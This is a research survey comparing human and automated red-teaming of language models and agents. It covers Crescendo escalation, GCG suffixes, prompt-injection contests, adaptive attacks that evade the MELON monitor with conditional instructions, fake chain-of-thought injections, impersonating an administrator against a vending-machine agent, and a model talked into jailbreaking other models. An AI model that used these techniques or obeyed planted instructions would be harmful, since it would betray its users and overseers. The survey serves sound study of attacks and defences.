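Li and colleagues published 537 of the human jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, partly so that others could use them to build automated attacks. Some researchers were already learning from human attempts. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers watched 92 people try to jailbreak models and used what they learned to build a prototype that writes jailbreaks automatically. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a larger effort based on real users' chats. The researchers picked out jailbreak tactics by hand, then had GPT-4 extract more. They used these tactics to generate new attacks and to train models to resist them, so a tactic from one user's conversation could be reused in thousands of others.

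Gradual escalation went from a manual technique to a program in a little over a year. In the interviews of 2022–2023, one person described asking a model how to get more paper clips, then a thousand tons, then a million, until it suggested turning all the matter on Earth into paper clips. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) turned the same principle into a general attack called Crescendo, which opens with a harmless question and builds each new message on the model's last reply. According to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), this exploits the model's tendency to follow recent text, especially text it wrote itself.

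Russinovich and colleagues also wrote a program to run the attack over several turns, and it worked on leading models of the time. They may have thought of escalation independently, since salespeople and con artists have long used it on people. Their paper appeared four months before the study of human testers, but that study, the best-known comparison of the period, did not include Crescendo because its code was not yet available.

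Most early programs that wrote readable attacks recombined human ideas. People supplied PAIR's three kinds of persuasion, the styles in the Rainbow Teaming grid and the tactics in WildTeaming. GCG is the clearest exception. Jailbreakers already knew that it helped to make a model begin by agreeing, but GCG's suffixes resembled nothing they had written. Access to gradients let GCG search among strings that a person would have no reason to try.

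People recombined ideas too, as the players of Tensor Trust did every day, and some of their material came from machines. One player said GPT-4 had first written a phrase that players used to make the model doubt its earlier instructions. A tester attacking CYGNET had another chatbot write fake scholarly articles to mislead it. These studies show that people had found most of the main types of readable attack before anyone automated them, though that advantage might not last once AI attackers could learn from their own successes. The studies can't show that people were more original per attempt, because none of them measured what share of either side's successful tactics was new.

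## Human and automated attackers counted against each other, 2025

Three studies from 2025 each counted human and automated successes against the same language models, and their results seem to disagree. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that people who automated their attacks did better than people who typed them. Nasr and colleagues found that a crowd of people beat a search program. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, found expert testers and AI attackers almost level. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defined a human attacker, an automated attacker and a success.

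### Who automates on Crucible

Crucible is a website of hacking puzzles run by the security company Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, the user has to extract a secret string from the instructions of a language model that has been told not to reveal it. Other puzzles give the model access to a database or a command line. Users can type into a chat window or send prompts from a program, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code. Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 400 days of logs up to March 2025, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Many of the puzzles used models that were already old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

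Only 1.97% of the attempts worked. The paper's headline success rates are much higher because they group each user's attempts at a challenge and count the group as a success if any attempt worked.

| How the user worked on the challenge | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above) | 347 | 69.5% |

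The paper gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated their attacks and, elsewhere, as the share of attacks that were automated, but the number fits the share of pairs.

The logs did not show who was running a program, so Mulla and colleagues inferred this from behaviour. They labelled a session as automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it contained ten or fewer. A classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

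These rules make it hard to separate the effect of automation from the effect of effort. Someone who tries three prompts and leaves counts as a manual failure, but a user has to do far more work to count as an automated one. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. People who write a script for a puzzle can program and have usually decided to solve it, and both would raise their success rate even if the script didn't help. To separate these effects, Dreadnode would have had to randomly assign users to one method or the other.

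The choice of puzzle biases the comparison the other way. People have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can quickly solve by hand, so the automated attempts skew toward harder puzzles. That may be why users who combined both methods did worse than those who only automated, since many who combined them had probably turned to a program after failing by hand. The paper still recommends combining the methods.

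The same selection affects the solve times. The median was 1.5 minutes for successful manual solvers and 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. The paper reports this as a 5.2-fold advantage for people, although the medians differ by a factor of almost eight, and attributes some of the gap to easy puzzles. The times also include periods when users were away. On one puzzle the manual median was 3.9 minutes but the manual average was 321 hours, presumably because some people came back weeks later.

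Users who automated their attacks had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Many of those rates come from only a few people. On a puzzle called *turtle*, the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without, but only about four users had automated.

The paper gives an example of each method. In the automated example, a session sent 614 variations of a database request to a model guarding a table named "concessions". The last variation asked for "confessions" inside a comment, and the model refused the request but printed the table anyway. In the manual example, a user asked for the answer to a riddle and promised to guess the riddle from it. The answer was the secret string, which the model printed on the user's twelfth attempt.

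In the first example, somebody still had to decide which parts of the request to vary, so Crucible mostly compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. It is good evidence that persistence helps attackers succeed and that scripts make persistence easy, but weak evidence about whether a machine can come up with new kinds of attack.

### Twelve defences and one contest

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. They argued that those tests had used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose programs not tailored to the defence. They used adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to how each defence behaves, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

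Such revision made attacks on one defence, MELON, more successful. MELON runs an agent twice on the same documents, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise them. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from text planted in the documents, and MELON blocks it. A search program given no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time against one model, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers gave the program a description of the defence, it soon began writing conditional instructions for the agent to follow during the real task and ignore when summarising. Its success rate rose to 95%.

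The search program followed much the same steps as the one in the earlier email example, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

To test human attackers, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges ran in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars and messages. Contestants wrote the text to plant and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read that text. Nobody told them whether a defence was running. In some cases the search program had better information, because it received the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to get past.

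The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 22 (75%), and the search did better than the other two.

The best person beat the program by about two scenarios, which could easily be luck. This also compares the best of three people with a single run of the program. On the other hand, some contestants who skipped scenarios may have been stronger, and people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues mention the uneven effort and say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each scenario.

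They also found that people as a group needed fewer queries, but the counting method favours the group. A scenario counts as broken within 50 queries if any one participant broke it in 50 or fewer. If 200 people took part, they could have made as many as 10,000 queries between them.

The search's success depended heavily on the underlying model. In a larger set of tests, the search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the defence, and GPT-5 Mini in 47% to 81%. With no added defence, it broke GPT-5 Mini in 75%. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

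The automated search tried encodings, foreign languages, fake system logs and many other disguises. Nasr and colleagues write that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy, only ones already known from research or the internet. This fits the idea that search recombines what people have invented. But it was a quick look, and they do not report a similar check on the contestants' attacks, many of which may also have been familiar.

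People broke nine scenarios that one run of the automated search had failed to break. This is the most relevant result for the value of human testers, but people also made far more attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether they succeeded because they had better ideas or because they tried more times.

### What numbers alone can do

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to crowds if each of the n submissions has the same chance p of working, independently of the others. On some of the contest's challenges against GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. At that rate (p = 0.002), a hundred people making five attempts each (n = 500) would have a 63% chance of breaking the scenario, even if none of them had special talent. With 1,500 submissions, the chance is 95%.

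Real submissions are not independent, mainly because people know the same tricks. Suppose there are ten scenarios, of which nine block everything the crowd knows and one falls to 2% of submissions. The average success rate is still 0.2%, but 500 submissions to each scenario will almost always break the weak one and never break the others. The crowd breaks one of the ten scenarios, while the formula predicts six. Adding people who know the same tricks would not help, but adding one person with a different idea might.

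The contest's rules also distorted p. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest working prompt on each challenge won $200, so people who had already broken a scenario had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of the same attack. Those later successes raised the success rate without reflecting how hard the attack was to find. Beginners and people who spammed the submission button lowered the rate.

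The search program could also break more scenarios with repeated runs. If each run had the same 69% chance in every scenario, and runs were independent, two runs would break 90% of the scenarios on average and three would break 97%. Four runs, at 3,200 queries per scenario, would break all 29 about three times in four. At the other extreme, if every run broke the same 20 scenarios and no others, repeating the search would add nothing.

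The gap between 69% and 100% probably overstates the human advantage, because it compares a single automated run with several hundred people. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and thought that several independent runs would help significantly. Since most runs levelled off by 200 queries, four short runs from different starting points might even have done better than one run of 800.

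### Two public contests

Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests, ran two of them in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which lasted a month in March and April. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which lasted three weeks later that year.

| | Agent contest | Prompt-injection arena |
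|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

No automated attacker competed in either event, although Wallace and colleagues later ran GPT-Red on the arena's scenarios. By themselves, the contests show how a crowd succeeds. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, helped to analyse the arena's results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that such events are useful for testing because real attackers keep adjusting their methods, so models that resist known attacks can still fail against new ones.

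In the agent contest, people could attack an agent through chat or by planting text in material it would read. Planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The arena allowed attacks only through planted text and usually required them to stay hidden. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. To win, the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, leave it out of the summary and give no sign that anything happened. Contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a real attacker usually lacks.

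#### A few people and a few templates

The arena's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, its most robust model, provide a check on the crowd formula. People made about 12,000 attempts against it in the 37 scenarios of the main event, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 0.5% of them worked. If attempts had been independent and evenly spread, each scenario would have had an 80% chance of at least one successful attack, so about 30 scenarios should have been broken, but only 13 were. Some scenarios certainly attracted more attempts than others, but the gap could also arise if people who found a working attack kept using it.

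There is other evidence that people reused attacks heavily. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly the same wording that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, like the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, and giving it a fake control panel. The next three groups also came from one participant each.

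A few people were responsible for a good part of the crowd's success, and a large contest is partly a way for an organiser to find them. The total number of attempts is a bad measure of human effort when comparing people with machines, because a rare good idea made many later attempts easy and most of the other attempts may have contributed nothing.

Successes in the arena grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, and faster when someone found a template that worked widely. Attackers reused templates so much that successes could keep growing without anyone finding new weaknesses. The number of broken scenarios is a better measure of the range of weaknesses found, though one template could break many scenarios.

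#### Attacks that travel

After the arena, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same one-way pattern in a replay of 4,700 attacks from the agent contest. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

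This suggests that testers could concentrate human effort on the most robust model available and have a program try the resulting attacks on the rest. The replays used only attacks that people had already written. But the pattern does not prove that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on an easy model to a harder one, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the transfer rates. Chance also plays a part, since many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken.

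#### Are more capable models harder to break?

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, if at all. The arena's analysis compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, that result could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

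The developer made more difference. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% on Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, so the more capable models were harder to break. In the agent contest, GPT-4.5 showed no such gain over GPT-4o, although it was about ten times as large. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. These results suggest that robustness comes from specific training against attacks and that better general abilities alone may not provide it, which matters for predicting how long human testers will keep finding failures.

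### Models persuaded to attack other models

Most capable models refuse to help with jailbreaking, so earlier researchers often used weaker models as attackers. Kritz and colleagues instead jailbroke a capable model first, then used it as the attacker. One of them, an experienced red-teamer, wrote a long conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to agree that attacking other models would be good for safety. The same conversation, placed at the start of a new session, also turned almost every other model they tried into an attacker. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept reverting to refusals, and DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the task.

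The attacker then worked in cycles, with up to ten for each strategy. In each cycle, it planned an approach, exchanged several messages with the target, and received a judge model's report on what had gone wrong. Its failed attempts stayed in its context, so it could learn from them. Like the human testers in the 2024 study, and unlike most automated attackers, it had several turns and a memory of how the target had reacted. Both mattered, because no attacker produced a useful jailbreak in its first cycle.

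For comparison, six in-house testers followed the procedure of Li and colleagues. Scale AI, which employs the researchers, reported that the testers got GPT-4o to answer 98% of the harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it to answer 93%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91%. A later version of the paper included newer attackers, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5%.

In 2024, professional testers had beaten six automated attacks by a wide margin on most defences, so this is a clear sign that the gap was closing, though it is less clear that it had closed. GPT-4o was an easy target, and when both sides score close to 100%, the test can't show which is better. People checked the human jailbreaks, while another model, o3, gave the final verdict on those written by models. Kritz and colleagues advise against reading the numbers as a contest between models and people, and say the comparison between AI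 attackers matters more.

The attackers' results differed much more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target. The best AI attacker, o3, scored 60.5% but was still less effective than the best comparison method.

Kritz and colleagues saw some attacks by the models that they thought neither people nor earlier programs would have written. In one message, o3 combined a historical setting, many euphemisms, reasons for needing the information and enough technical detail to pass for an expert. This is an impression from reading examples, as is the remark by Nasr and colleagues that their search had found nothing completely new. The two impressions may both be right, since each of o3's tricks was familiar but it was unusual to combine so many in one message.

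Each AI attacker first had ten cycles to try a strategy of its own. If that failed, it worked through eight strategies written by experienced human testers, with up to 80 more cycles. Success rates rose, especially against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this doesn't establish that human ideas matter most against strong targets, because the extra cycles may explain some of the gain. Giving the attackers those 80 cycles for their own strategies would have shown how much the testers' ideas contributed.

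## AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2026

The jailbroken models that Kritz and colleagues used as attackers could learn from a failed attempt only while it stayed in their context. Reinforcement learning stores such lessons in the attacker's weights. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early attacker trained this way to write prompt injections against the company's browser agent. Before committing to an attack, it could try drafts on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI said the attacker also found strategies that its human testers had not,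 but did not identify them.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale and trains the defender at the same time.

### One round of training

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks an assistant for a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp, and the assistant searches the web. At a point like this, the training program interrupts the task, gives GPT-Red a goal (here, financial theft) and lets it edit one search result. GPT-Red can't change the user's request, the assistant's instructions or the search tool.

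GPT-Red saves a draft to a file and sends it to the defender. The program inserts the draft, runs the defender from that point, and returns a record of what the defender did, often with the defender's token probabilities and comments from a judge model. GPT-Red can revise and retest the draft until it stops or runs out of time. It then submits one attack, and only that attack counts. In the football example, the attack resembled the assistant's own working notes and included a requirement that the PDF tell parents to wire their fees to a certain bank account. GPT-5.1 put the instruction in the agenda.

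GPT-Red earns a reward if the submitted attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The program then updates both models and starts another round.

Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red writes programs to run its tests. In one task, the defender had to identify the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that sent five phrasings five times each, and four of them produced the wrong answer every time. In another task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. On Crucible, people had to decide whether a puzzle was worth writing a script for.

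### Checks on invalid attacks

Because a program rewarded for success may learn to cheat, Wallace and colleagues give GPT-Red no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. They enforce these rules with ordinary code and model judges. An edited tool response may have to keep its expected format or stay within a length limit. If GPT-Red replaces a document with an image, the image must still contain the facts the user needs. In the jailbreak tasks, the checks reject a message that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation, because the translation would give the user no new information.

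Some of the attacks counted as successes were still dubious. In one example, the system instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked the defender to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. Such successes expose a badly written rule or grader more than a weakness in the defender, though finding badly written rules can also be useful.

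Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest published training run for safety. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, while the adversary that beat KataGo started from random weights. It could draw on anything GPT-5.5 had learned from people's writing about jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it is hard to say how much of what it found was its own invention.

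### Why attackers repeat themselves

Training an attacker to succeed tends to make its attacks more alike. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this with small open models. For each harmful request, the attacker writes 16 attacks, and each attack scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training then strengthens or weakens each attack according to

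(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attacks work. Each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three successes use the same trick and the fourth uses a new one, training reinforces the common trick three times and the new one once, because all four get the same value. The attacker will probably use the common trick more in the next round, and the imbalance grows. Only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this.

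Tava measured the variety of the attacks by converting them to vectors that represent their meaning and averaging the distance between attacks written for the same request. After 24 updates, this distance was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained attacker's in three runs. Over the same training, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt against a fixed defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

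In two of the runs, the variety of attacks rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level before it fell. Tava looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which makes the final figures somewhat less reliable. Distance in meaning is also only a rough guide to coverage, since two attacks can look very different and exploit the same weakness.

OpenAI ran into the same problem. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When that defender was kept fixed, the attacker became good at beating it but did less well against other models and was more likely to suffer mode collapse. Similarly, further training against a newer KataGo had made the Go adversary worse at beating the old one.

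Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by training against many defenders, including some that strongly resisted particular kinds of attack. For example, if three defenders are each vulnerable to a different trick, an attacker that always uses the same trick wins a third of the time. An attacker that tests all three tricks on each defender, then submits the one that works, wins every time. Training therefore rewards testing, and the attacker has to keep using all three tricks.

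In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks found for one defender often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. This is decent evidence that attacks varied across defenders. Wallace and colleagues also found the attacks strongly diverse within a single scenario, but they relied on their own reading of them, and a measure like Tava's would have been more convincing.

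Training the defenders alongside the attacker also made the attacker keep finding new strategies. Its success rate against a defender fell when the defender learned to resist one strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later it used more elaborate attacks. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so the attacker had mostly kept its earlier skills.

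### What 84% against 13% measures

OpenAI's best-known result comes from testing GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection arena. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". The paper calls the same measure an average attack success rate, which is different from the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded. Neither the announcement nor the paper explains how OpenAI calculated the 13%.

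The arena's results rule out two readings of the 13% figure for GPT-5.1. It is too high to be the share of all attempts that worked, since Dziemian and colleagues report that people's attempts worked 8.5% of the time on the most vulnerable of the 13 models. It is also too low to be the share of scenarios in which anybody broke the model, since even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest such share, failed in 35% of its scenarios.

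The 13% could also have come from either of two other calculations. One is the share of judged submissions that succeeded, which was 12.8% (8,648 of 67,634), but that share covers all 13 models, and contestants could try an attack before submitting it for judging. The other is the success rate of the arena's attacks when replayed against GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks for such tests, and only 109 of them (4%) had originally succeeded against GPT-5.1. In a replay, most of the human attacks would have been aimed at a different model, while GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 itself.

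Under both explanations, the 13% is an average over individual attacks, as the paper's wording implies, so it doesn't show much about what a group of people can break. By the measure used in 2025, which counts a scenario as broken if any person succeeds, people's score on GPT-5.1 would be at least 35% and perhaps much higher.

The 2025 comparison by Nasr and colleagues used that more generous measure, and people scored 100% to the search program's 69%, even though a human attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's original task, while the program's attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The 2025 figures compare the best result from a whole crowd with one run of a program, whereas the 2026 figures compare the average human attack with the attack that GPT-Red submitted after private testing. Each measure favoured the side that won, so the two results don't show a swing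 from 100–69 in people's favour to 84–13 against them.

Comparisons between AI attackers in the same test are easier to interpret. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without seeing how the defender reacted, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of tests. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from testing before it submits and partly from training. People in the arena could test attacks too, so a fair comparison would have counted only the attack each person finally chose.

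A separate exercise shows more clearly what the training added. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker had three runs and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the hard ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

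The arena also fixed the target, the goal and the place for the planted text in advance, so people got no credit for thinking of a danger the organisers had missed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red".

### The fake chain of thought

The football example uses a type of attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and they generally act on the conclusions. The attack imitates those thoughts inside a web page or message, and the defender treats the planted text as something it has already worked out. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues credit an early version of GPT-Red with discovering this type of attack, and say the attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

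Outside researchers found the trick independently, and probably earlier. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered it in OpenAI's public contest to find flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes their entry, in which a made-up policy let users with a lucky coin receive restricted information. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* reported the contest's rankings on 27 August 2025. OpenAI has not said when its own attacker found the trick, but it dates the GPT-Red forerunners used to train its production models to the six months before July 2026.

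Contestants in the prompt-injection arena also used fake reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, but that was only 4.3%, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 95%, because the arena tested planted text on many models, most of them with reasoning switched off. Still, it suggests that success took more than having the idea, and that training made GPT-Red much better at carrying it out.

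The outside researchers also worked out why the attack succeeds. A model receives its input as one stream of text, with tags that mark which parts come from the user, from a tool or from the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that how a passage sounds influences the model more than its tag does.

To test this, they had a language model write fake reasoning in the style of each target and sent it without revision. On six OpenAI models, ordinary jailbreaks worked on 0% to 4% of harmful requests. Fake reasoning worked more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, the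 success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The researchers also put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. When they applied the classifier to a real conversation, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as coming from the user. In 1,000 attempts to steal data from an agent, the success rate rose from 2% for the attacks that confused the model least to 70% for those that confused it most.

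This explanation is useful because it predicts that other imitations will work, such as web text that sounds like the user. GPT-Red's rewards depend only on whether an attack succeeds, so its training does not encourage it to produce such explanations. People had done similar work in Go, where Wu explained the ring and Pelrine applied the attack to other programs by hand.

### New targets and less trained areas

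OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. Its attack included fake metadata that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

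The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system. But the attack relied on impersonating somebody in authority, an old trick already used in more than 100,000 attempts in the arena. People had also chosen the target, set the goals and supplied the simulation. No human testers attacked the system under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

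GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. It can already do some of this, and in one example it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. But its headline results come from planted text and a single submission. The 2024 study in which professional testers beat automated attacks was about harmful requests, and nearly all the testers' successes took more than one message. GPT-Red's results therefore do not show whether people still have an advantage in multi-message jailbreaks, where they had done best.

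### GPT-5.6 and old attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and the new model was much harder to break. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the arena's human attacks on it, the only success the grader recorded was a grading error. GPT-Red's own attacks in the arena's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

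The replay of human attacks is weak evidence about human attackers, because people would have revised their attacks after seeing them fail. Newer models often resist old attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues found that, in a replay, 45% of the arena's attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the arena.

GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red has a similar limitation, since the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo's first retrained version also held off the original adversary, but only until the adversary trained further. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on kinds of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of its training, although grading errors account for some of the failures. A better test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, or to have people attack it.

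Developers have kept paying people to attack their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five further rounds of the prompt-injection arena between the start of 2026 and August. It also announces a three-week public contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is sponsoring the contest with other leading developers.

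### Instructions as a source of variety

Training against many defenders can make attacks more varied, and so can varying the instructions that the attacker receives. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes using varied instructions at NVIDIA with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Somebody describes a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware. A larger model then lists specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise the request, and writes a rubric for judging the answers. Combining the examples and disguises produced more than 36,000 different training instructions.

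The small model writes an attack for each instruction. Its reward is lowest for output that contains no readable attack, a little higher for an attack that fails, and high for one that works. Training also improved its attacks for goals that Padmakumar and colleagues had held back. They judged those attacks with detection programs that weren't used in training, so the improvement didn't come merely from fitting one judge. But they compared the trained model with the same model before training, which doesn't show how it would compare with people. Someone also still has to think of each goal, though a sentence is now enough to describe it.

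*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets variety by keeping records of its attacks rather than by training the attacker. Its targets are personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which store instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them in later sessions, so an attack that gets into one of these files can keep working long afterwards. On its own, the model that generates the attacks keeps returning to a few familiar combinations of harm, strategy, stage and file. The program therefore counts the attacks it has collected for each combination, summarises the patterns it has used most, and prompts the model to avoid those patterns and fill the gaps.

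Each successful attack costs less than ten cents. The researchers turned 330 of the cases into a benchmark and ran it on seven agent programs with four leading models. Most of the combinations failed in more than half of the cases. Because the program had selected its cases by first trying them on one such assistant, this result doesn't mean that half of all attacks would work.

The records cover 1,080 combinations of nine kinds of harm, 12 strategies, two stages and five kinds of file. That is far more than a person could track while testing by hand. But the researchers chose the categories themselves, as the designers of the Rainbow Teaming grid did.

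### Agents that write attack algorithms

GPT-Red writes attacks, while in *Claudini* (2026) AI agents write the programs that search for attacks, work researchers used to do. The programs derive from GCG, which uses a model's gradients to tune a meaningless suffix. An agent reads the existing programs and their results, writes a new program, runs it with a fixed amount of computing power and uses the result to plan the next one.

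The agents' programs beat every earlier method in the comparison. On 40 dangerous requests that an OpenAI safety filter was supposed to catch, the best earlier method succeeded 48% of the time, while programs from two independent runs with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Agents also developed programs on a practice task, making unrelated small models print random tokens by adding a suffix. The best of these programs succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection tests against a Meta model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

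These gains depended heavily on earlier human work. In the main experiments, the agents started with a library of 33 published methods. The researchers repeated the practice task with only GCG in the library. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached on its practice targets (lower is better).

| Agent | Starting with GCG only | Starting with all 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
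| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The best human method had a loss of 3.78 as published and 1.70 after automatic tuning. When the agents started from GCG alone, Opus beat the published version but not the tuned one, and GPT-5.5 beat neither. The agents still had internet access in this test, so they could draw on other human work. Opus found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

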